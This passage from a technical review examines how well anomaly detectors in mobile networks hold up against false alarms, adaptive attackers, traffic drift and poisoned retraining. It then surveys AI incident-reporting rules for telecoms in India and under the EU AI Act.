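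*Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that a national operator uses in its 4G core. The operator's engineers accepted that only 60–70% of alarms would be real, as long as the false ones were easy to inspect. To reach 60%, the detector in the example above could raise at most 66 false alarms a day, or one for every 15,000 harmless windows, but it raises one for every 200. The engineers were also looking for faults of every kind, which are presumably much more common than attacks.

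Some detectors raise fewer false alarms. Alimohammadi and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged as few as 0.01% of honest records, and at that rate about half of the alarms in the example would be real. But it checks reports that arrive once a second, so 1,000 phones would send 86 million reports a day and cause at least 8,600 false alarms. An operator could tolerate that if each alarm only made the software drop one report, but not if each one alerted an engineer.

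Waiting for repeated alarms also helps. If the detector's mistakes were independent, requiring two flagged windows in a row would cut the 5,000 false alarms to about 25. But the mistakes can be related, because one football match can make many windows look abnormal at once. Averaging over many cells has a similar limit. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (Armstrong, 2026), an Ericsson study of four live networks, found that cells' measurements rise and fall together so much that the average of a large group carried only as much evidence as 6 to 14 independent cells.

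### Near-perfect scores on recorded attacks

*SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether 5G detectors can withstand an attacker who adapts. The test used a public dataset with five kinds of attack on PFCP, the protocol that controls the UPF. The attacks flood the core with messages, delete subscribers' sessions, change forwarding rules, corrupt session recovery after a failure, or set up sessions with an invalid type. All five exploit the kind of missing check described earlier.

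The researchers trained 12 standard detectors on 21,341 normal packets. They also built four ensembles, each feeding the scores of five detectors into a classifier that makes the final decision. The best single detector was HBOS, which records how often each feature value occurs in normal traffic and gives packets with rare values a high anomaly score. Its F1 score was 0.978, and the best ensemble's was 0.999.

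These scores would be very different on a live network, where attacks are rarer. About 19% of the test packets were attacks (1,085 out of 5,817), although the paper's own guidelines say a test should keep attacks as rare as they are in real traffic. The published figures imply that HBOS wrongly flagged about 23 of the 4,732 normal packets, or 0.5%, the same rate as in the opening example. In the test, 98% of its alarms were real, but that would fall to about 2% if only one packet in 10,000 were malicious. The best ensemble wrongly flagged about three normal packets, so about 14% of its alarms would be real at that lower attack rate.

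The test is also too small to show that a detector is good enough. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 4,732 normal packets could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate of one in 1,600, far above the one in 15,000 that the engineers' standard would allow.

Flooding made up about 95% of the attack packets, so a detector that caught only floods would still seem to catch about 95% of attacks. The breakdown by attack type in Manca and colleagues' published version shows that HBOS missed every packet that deleted a session or had an invalid session type. Both attacks can cut off a subscriber, but together they account for only 25 test packets, so missing them all hardly lowered the detector's score.

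The ensembles have a different problem: they probably learned from the same five attacks used to test them. The paper states that the validation data used to train their final classifiers contained no malicious packets, but its table of packet counts lists 1,085. The table is probably right, because a classifier that separates attacks from normal traffic needs examples of both. Training on the test attacks would explain why all four ensembles caught every session deletion when none of the 12 single detectors caught any. It would also make their scores weak evidence of how well they detect unknown attacks, which are the main reason to use an anomaly detector.

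Overall figures can also mask poor detection in individual network slices. Suppose 95% of attacks hit a broadband slice, where a detector catches 99% of them, and 5% hit a slice for industrial machines, where it catches 20%. The overall detection rate is still about 95%. An operator needs separate figures for each slice, for both ordinary and disguised attacks, because the slices with the least traffic may carry the most urgent services.

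### What happens when the attacker adapts

Manca and colleagues then let the attacker disguise the attacks. They assume an attacker with considerable access, who can send forged PFCP messages into the core, has the software that computes the detector's features, and can see which messages the detector flags and the score it gives each one. The attacker doesn't know which type of detector the operator uses or how it works inside.

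The attacker may change only the parts of a message that the attack doesn't need. In the random version, the attacker replaces them with values seen in earlier traffic and gets one try per packet. In the optimised version, a search program gets up to 100 tries per packet. It keeps the variants with the lowest scores, mixes and alters them, and tries again.

Random changes rarely fooled the detectors. Ten of the 12 single detectors and all four ensembles still caught every disguised packet. Optimised changes fooled HBOS 98.4% of the time and the ensembles 98.4% to 100% of the time. Four single detectors were never fooled, but they were unreliable to begin with, each either missing about half of the attack packets or flagging nearly a third of normal ones.

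The researchers repeated everything after rescaling the features so that those with large or extreme values no longer dominated. The results changed considerably, and the table shows a selection of them. The false-alarm column is calculated from the paper's precision figures and packet counts.

| Detector | Attack packets caught without disguise | Normal packets wrongly flagged | Success of optimised disguise |
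|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 98% | 0.5% | 98% |
| HBOS, rescaled | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours, rescaled | 53% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Gaussian mixture, rescaled | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Best ensemble | 100% | 0.06% | 100% |
| A typical ensemble, rescaled | 99% | 0.1% | 49–50% |

Rescaling made HBOS impossible to fool in this test, but it then detected only floods. The Gaussian mixture, which models normal traffic as a set of overlapping clusters, detected everything and was never fooled. But it would raise about 320,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million traffic windows a day.

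The nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far a packet is from the most similar normal ones, may be the most useful of the six, even though it caught the smallest share of attacks. It caught every packet of three of the four rarer attacks and about half of the flood packets, which is more than enough to reveal a flood. It raised one false alarm, and the optimised disguise never evaded it. However, it missed every session deletion, and the three rarer attacks it caught total only 46 packets, so an operator would need a much larger test before relying on it.

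These results may exaggerate what a real attacker could do. The researchers altered the features that the software computes from a message, within limits they chose by hand to keep the message valid, but did not produce complete traffic that they could replay on a network. Some of the altered messages might not work on a real network. An attacker who can send forged messages into the core has also got past the most important defences, and authentication between components would stop many such messages whatever they looked like. Still, a detector is supposed to help when those defences fail, and a score of 0.999 evidently doesn't show that it will.

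### When normal traffic changes

A detector can also get worse without an attacker, because it compares new traffic with a record of past traffic, and what counts as normal can change over time, which researchers call drift. Armstrong measured drift with five weeks of data from four operators' live networks in late 2025. The detector, trained only on the first week, sorted cells into 15 groups with similar behaviour and flagged any hour in which a cell was too far from its group's usual measurements. To imitate faults, Armstrong replaced 30% of the test data with measurements from cells in other groups.

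| Network | Cells | Faults caught after one week | Faults caught after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 537 | 48.7% | 48.4% |
| B | 4,987 | 73.8% | 52.7% |
| C | 12,861 | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| D | 6,136 | 60.7% | 56.5% |

Three networks changed slowly, but on network B the detector lost more than a quarter of its detection rate in three weeks. Records of cells taken out of service didn't explain the change. In a separate test on network B, the detector's false alarm rate was 28%, although Armstrong had set it for 20%. Across the network's cells, that difference would mean about 10,000 extra flagged hours a day. Even 20% is far too high for alarms that people have to check, though Armstrong intended these flags to be combined into a smaller number of group alarms. The study used artificial faults, so it doesn't show how drift affects the detection of attacks.

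In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a cell to a working 5G test network. The existing anomaly detector misclassified harmless interference from the new cell as an attack or fault, which caused many false alarms, and its accuracy fell to between 30% and 50%. Collecting new data and retraining took about 20 minutes, almost as long as building a detector from scratch. An attacker who knew about a planned upgrade could presumably attack during those 20 minutes, when staff would expect strange alarms.

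Yu and colleagues retrain the detector before the network changes. Their software simulates the planned network and trains the detector on the data it generates. Detectors trained this way were 89% to 97.5% accurate from the start and needed only 1.3 to 2.4 minutes of adjustment. This works for changes the operator plans, but not for unpredicted shifts in customers' behaviour.

In a live network, someone also has to decide whether a lasting change is harmless. At the operator that Malacarne and colleagues studied, the detector flagged changes, but engineers had to find the causes. One group of alarms came from a configuration change that engineers had made on purpose, and the right response was to accept the new figures as normal. Other alarms led to the discovery of a call-time limit that someone had set too low and a fault in another company's network that disrupted about 30 base stations.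 One problem with roaming customers was detected before anyone complained.

Those cases are good evidence that a detector can be useful on a live network, but the measured accuracy is less impressive. On labelled data from another mobile network, Malacarne and colleagues' detector raised 389 separate alarms during a period with 70 real incidents. Only about 12% of the five-minute readings it flagged were abnormal, compared with 5% for random guessing. A more generous score counts an alarm as correct if it overlaps with an incident at all. By that measure, the detector's average F1 score was 0.69, but flagging every reading would have scored about 0.67.

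### Combining different detectors

One common reply is that an attacker who can fool one detector will struggle to fool several. The result depends on how the operator combines them. Suppose two detectors each have the error rates of the opening example, and their mistakes are independent:

| When the alarm sounds | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | What an attacker has to fool |
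|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags a window | 99 | 5,000 | 2% | That detector |
| Both detectors flag it | 98 | 25 | 80% | Either detector |
| At least one flags it | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | Both detectors |

Requiring both detectors to flag a window before raising an alarm nearly solves the false-alarm problem, but it lets an attacker escape by fooling only one of them. If either detector can raise the alarm alone, the attacker has to fool both, but false alarms increase. An operator could use both rules, rejecting a report on a single flag but requiring agreement before the software bans a phone or switches to fallback.

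Manca and colleagues' ensembles are evidence that more detectors do not always mean more protection. Three of the four included a detector called PCA, which the optimised disguise never fooled when PCA worked alone. Without rescaling, the attack still fooled those three ensembles 98.4% of the time, because the final classifier could outweigh PCA's score. Raising an alarm whenever PCA flagged a packet would have prevented this, but PCA wrongly flagged 31% of normal packets.

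All the detectors in the ensembles also examined the same features of the same packets. Detectors that use different data should be harder to fool at the same time. MARRS, for example, compares a cell's report with reports from other cells. Nobody has tested a combination of this kind against an attacker who can see its score and keep adjusting the attack.

### Features the attacker can't change

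An operator can also build the detector around information that the attacker can't alter. Results for DeepSlice and for Al-Eryani's trustworthy counters support this approach, but the traffic classifier that used only packet directions shows that protected information isn't always enough.

There is less evidence on anomaly detectors in the core. Manca and colleagues fixed the list of features that the attacker could change and did not compare it with shorter or longer lists. A promising approach is to check for things an attack can't do without. A flood needs many messages, so an attacker can't easily evade a simple message count without weakening the flood. The session hijack needs a duplicate identifier. But these checks, like searches for known attack patterns, can't cover an attack that nobody has studied.

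### Hiding the score and limiting tries

The optimised disguise relied on seeing the detector's score after every try, so an operator could keep the scores secret or limit how many tries an attacker gets, for example by blocking a sender after several alarms. Manca and colleagues didn't test either defence, but their results offer some indirect support. The disguise almost always failed with one try and no use of the score, and usually succeeded with up to 100 scored tries. Because these attacks differed in both the number of tries and the use of feedback, the results can't show which defence would help more.

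Hiding the score is probably not enough on its own. The method behind the APATE attack needs only a model's final decision, and an attacker can often work that out from whether a forged message took effect. An attacker can also practise on a substitute model, as in the NetGuise experiments and Gajjar and colleagues' attack.

Limiting tries looks more promising because many of the early ones would set off alarms, and an operator that noticed a run of alarms from one source could stop the search before it succeeded. This is another reason to reduce false alarms, since a hundred failed tries would stand out among 50 daily alarms but might go unnoticed among 5,000.

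### Retraining without learning from the attacker

Regular retraining is the obvious remedy for drift, and it can be quick. Armstrong's software could regroup the cells of even the largest network in less than three seconds. Armstrong recommends doing this every week on network B and every two weeks on the others, with an extra update whenever the cells' typical measurements have moved too far. These schedules assume that each update fully restores the detector's performance, which the study didn't test. The proposed trigger is also only a rough guide to how much detection has worsened, because network C's measurements eventually moved further than network B's but its detection rate fell much less.

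An unnecessary update takes almost no computing time, but every update gives an attacker a chance to change what the detector classifies as normal. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for predicting network performance, 3GPP's specifications allow automatic retraining when a model's performance falls. An attacker could cause such a fall, as in the mobility-prediction study, and the system would then retrain on the attacker's data without anyone checking it.

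A patient attacker could avoid causing any sudden fall. For example, a cell could overstate its data rate by 2% in the first week, then raise the reported rate by another 2% every week. Each report would look much like the previous week's, so a detector that retrains weekly might never raise an alarm. After a year, the cell would be reporting about 2.8 times its true rate. Some remedies for drift make this attack easier. LEAF, an earlier system for cellular networks that Yu and colleagues describe, discards some old data. That helps a model keep up with real changes, but the old data may be the only record of the cell's reports from before the attack.

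An operator could therefore keep a fixed set of trusted data and test each new version of the detector on it before use. If the new version accepts reports that the old one would have rejected, an engineer can look for a reason, such as a new antenna, and check the cell's claimed speed with a test phone. The operator could also keep data that set off an alarm out of the training set until someone has explained the alarm. The experience of Malacarne and colleagues supports having experts decide what counts as the new normal. But none of these drift studies included an attacker trying to influence the retraining, so it is unknown how much protection these checks would give.

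## What the public record shows and what operators must report

All the attacks on traffic models described so far took place in simulators or laboratories, or used recorded traffic. It is unknown whether anyone has used an adversarial input to mislead such a model in a live 5G network. Public records can't settle the question, because databases of AI failures contain little about telecoms and operators have few duties to report such an event.

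### What the incident databases contain

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) reviews several public collections of AI failures. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications, but the paper gives personal views. Two of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, rely on open submissions, so they mostly contain harms that outsiders can see, such as those on social media. A third, run by the OECD, uses machine learning to find incidents in news reports. These methods would probably miss a case in which a steering model performed badly for a week and the operator switched it off without telling the public.

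Agarwal and Nene name no case in which shaped traffic or false measurements misled a traffic model on a live network. The closest is a 2022 incident at T-Mobile, which they treat as a cybersecurity event and cite for flawed decisions in network control, but they don't attribute those decisions to an adversarial input. They were looking for gaps in the databases rather than attacks, and they last consulted the two main databases in March 2025, so there may be older cases they had no reason to mention, or newer ones.

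### Why silence is weak evidence

An attack becomes public only if the operator notices a problem, traces it to an adversarial input and reports it. Each step can easily fail. A cell full of padded downloads looks much like a cell on a busy evening, and an operator that does find the cause has commercial reasons to keep it private. However, Mathan Babu Kasilingam of Vodafone's Indian business said in February 2026 that operators already log errors and bias in their AI systems internally (Digital Watch, *AI Automation in Telecom*, 2026).

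A calculation with invented numbers shows how little silence proves. Suppose operators notice half of all such attacks, trace a fifth of those to an adversarial input, and publish a fifth of the cases they trace. The chance that any one attack becomes public, q, is then 2%. If someone starts with a probability p that one attack has happened, the probability after hearing of none is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

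If p is 20%, silence lowers the probability only to 19.7%. A law that forced operators to publish every case they traced would raise q to 10%, and silence would still lower the probability only to 18.4%. If operators also noticed 90% of attacks and traced 80% of those, q would be 72% and the probability would fall to 6.5%. A reporting duty therefore reveals little unless operators can also detect attacks and trace them.

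The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. If each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public (q = 2%), 50 independent attacks would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one public case.

The lack of publicly reported attacks is not evidence of a cover-up either. There may have been few models worth attacking, since there is little public evidence that operators let models set priorities or steer phones.

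### What would count as an incident

Agarwal and Nene propose a legal definition of a telecommunications AI incident. It covers any event or malfunction, deliberate or not, in which the use of AI in a telecoms network or service leads directly or indirectly to at least one of the following:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of the network's functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
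- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
- harm to people, property or the environment.

This would clearly cover a successful attack on a traffic model, but almost any mistake by a model could also be an "unpredictable outcome". Agarwal and Nene deal with this by making reports compulsory only for high-risk incidents, but they leave regulators to decide which incidents are high-risk.

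Their examples show why the cause of an incident matters. In one, a traffic management system shares capacity unfairly by prioritising low-value traffic, which they class as neither a security incident nor a data breach. In another, an attacker uses adversarial inputs to get past AI-based traffic monitoring, which they class as a security incident. The padded download described earlier fits both descriptions, because a deliberate act causes the system to prioritise low-value traffic. An operator that doesn't know about the padding would see only the unfair sharing of capacity.

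Some failures involve no attacker. Agarwal and Nene take an example from the O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind Open RAN. An operator trains a model to aim antenna beams, using data mostly from users along a diagonal path across a square area. If the operator tests the model on data from the same path, it seems to work perfectly, but users elsewhere in the square may get worse service. There would be no security incident to report, and the operator might never learn of the problem.

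### The gap in Indian law

India's 2024 telecom security rules require operators to report security incidents within six hours. They define a security incident as an event that poses a "real or potential risk" to telecom cyber security. Companion rules for critical telecom infrastructure set the same deadline and also require reports only of security incidents. India's data protection law requires reports only when personal data is compromised. Agarwal and Nene conclude that no Indian law requires an operator to report a model that gives some users worse service because of bias, or one that gradually deteriorates as traffic changes.

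For adversarial inputs, the gap is narrower than this suggests, because a potential risk is enough to trigger the duty. An operator that found a partner's cell sending false reports would probably have to report it. But six hours is a short time to work out whether a strange decision was an attack or a mistake. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an app developer who shapes the app's own traffic to gain priority, since that developer hasn't broken into anything. Agarwal and Nene don't discuss this case.

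### The objection to wider duties

Operators can object that wider reporting duties would take time from teams that are already short-staffed and expose weaknesses to attackers, competitors and customers. Agarwal and Nene accept much of this. They list a shortage of people who can assess AI failures, the fear of legal consequences, and the risk that some companies would benefit from others' reports without contributing any. They also think the stigma of an "AI failure" makes companies more reluctant to report it than an ordinary fault.

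One proposal would require operators to report high-risk incidents and give those that report in good faith some protection from liability. An existing technical body would keep the reports in a secure, anonymised database. Regulators would assess performance and fairness, so operators would not have to disclose how their models work. India could first pilot the scheme under a provision of its 2023 telecoms law that allows regulated experiments.

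This addresses concerns about trade secrets better than concerns about exposure. In a country with only a few large operators, the date and place of an incident may be enough to identify the company, and removing those details would make the report less useful to others. The same body could also punish operators that failed to report, which could make them less candid about borderline cases. Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, prefer an independent ombudsman for AI incidents in every industry. An ombudsman might be easier to trust, but with such a broad remit would need outside help to recognise a manipulated steering model.

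### India's voluntary standard

India has adopted a common format for recording these incidents but doesn't require operators to use it. The Gazette of India (2026) published the notice of the standard, TEC 57090:2025, on 24 April 2026. The standard comes from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the government body that sets India's telecoms standards. The notice doesn't specify whether operators must use it, but two months earlier TEC's head, Syed Tausif Abbas, had described the standard as voluntary at the event that Digital Watch reported on.

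According to Abbas, a report has 30 main fields. They include the name and purpose of the AI application, the technology it uses and the kind of harm that resulted. Details that identify the person reporting are removed later. The standard then classifies the incident in four ways:

- **Type**, such as a loss of service quality, a security breach or mismanagement of the AI
- **Affected system**, such as the core, the radio network or connected devices
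- **Severity**, from low to critical
- **Cause**, if known.

An operator that noticed padded downloads in its priority class could record a loss of service quality, list the core as the affected system and rate the severity low or moderate. The cause would be the most important entry, because other operators could check their own traffic for the same trick if they knew the packets had been padded on purpose. Writing only "classifier error" would make the record look like thousands of others.

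The standard doesn't tell operators how to fix anything. Abbas compared it to the early days of computer security, when countries set up emergency response teams only after incidents had begun to accumulate. He expects operators to benefit from analysing their own records, and policymakers from receiving all the records in one format. Agarwal and Nene had proposed a similar scheme in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). A common format is of little use to anyone else unless operators share their records. An early draft of the standard came with plans for a central government database, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is drafting a comparable standard for cable networks.

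### Whether a priority model is "high-risk" in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems in many industries. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output. Where appropriate, protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and to inputs designed to make the model err. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. An operator could therefore need hardening, monitoring and some form of fallback. The article does not specify how robust a system must be, and the technical standards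 that should supply the detail are late.

All this applies to a traffic-priority model only if it is a safety component, and a 2026 amendment makes that less likely. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't qualify. That almost certainly excludes a model that shares out capacity so that more customers get good video, as well as most steering models.

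The case is stronger for a model that the provider designed to keep emergency calls connected or to deliver control signals to an electricity network on time. A classifier is harder to judge if the vendor sells it as a way to use capacity efficiently but an operator relies on it to recognise urgent traffic. Its failure would be just as dangerous as if the vendor had called it a safety system.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a label such as "performance optimiser" doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. However, the draft applies this rule to AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and it may not extend to networks. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are also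 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Anomaly detectors may also be exempt. Recital 55 of the 2024 Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a detector used only to find attackers would not be a safety component.

### What would have to be reported, and from when

The AI Act would rarely require a report, even for a high-risk model. A "serious incident" must involve a death or serious harm to health, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Agarwal and Nene object that this definition misses the slow or partial failures that telecoms AI is most likely to cause. Read literally, "irreversible" might exclude even an outage as large as the one at Rogers, since service returned after about 26 hours. If a high-risk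 AI system had caused the Optus outage, it could have qualified because of the deaths linked to it.

The table applies the Indian and European rules to four invented cases and assumes that the model counts as high-risk in the EU.

| Event | India's six-hour duty | EU report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| A steering model slowly gets worse in one district | No | Probably not |
| Padded downloads gain priority, and the operator blames the model | Arguably, but the operator doesn't know it | No |
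| The operator discovers that a partner's cell is sending false reports | Probably | No |
| An attack on steering blocks emergency calls and someone dies | Yes | Yes |

The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, also requires European operators to report significant incidents, whether or not AI is involved.

The AI Act's requirements for this category of high-risk system now apply from 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU postponed both these requirements and the rules that define high-risk systems. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, but it concerns high-risk systems, so in practice it probably starts on the same date.

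The Act covers a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Operators retrain traffic models regularly. If retraining on new data doesn't count as a significant design change, a model installed in November 2027 could run for years without having to meet the Act's robustness requirements.
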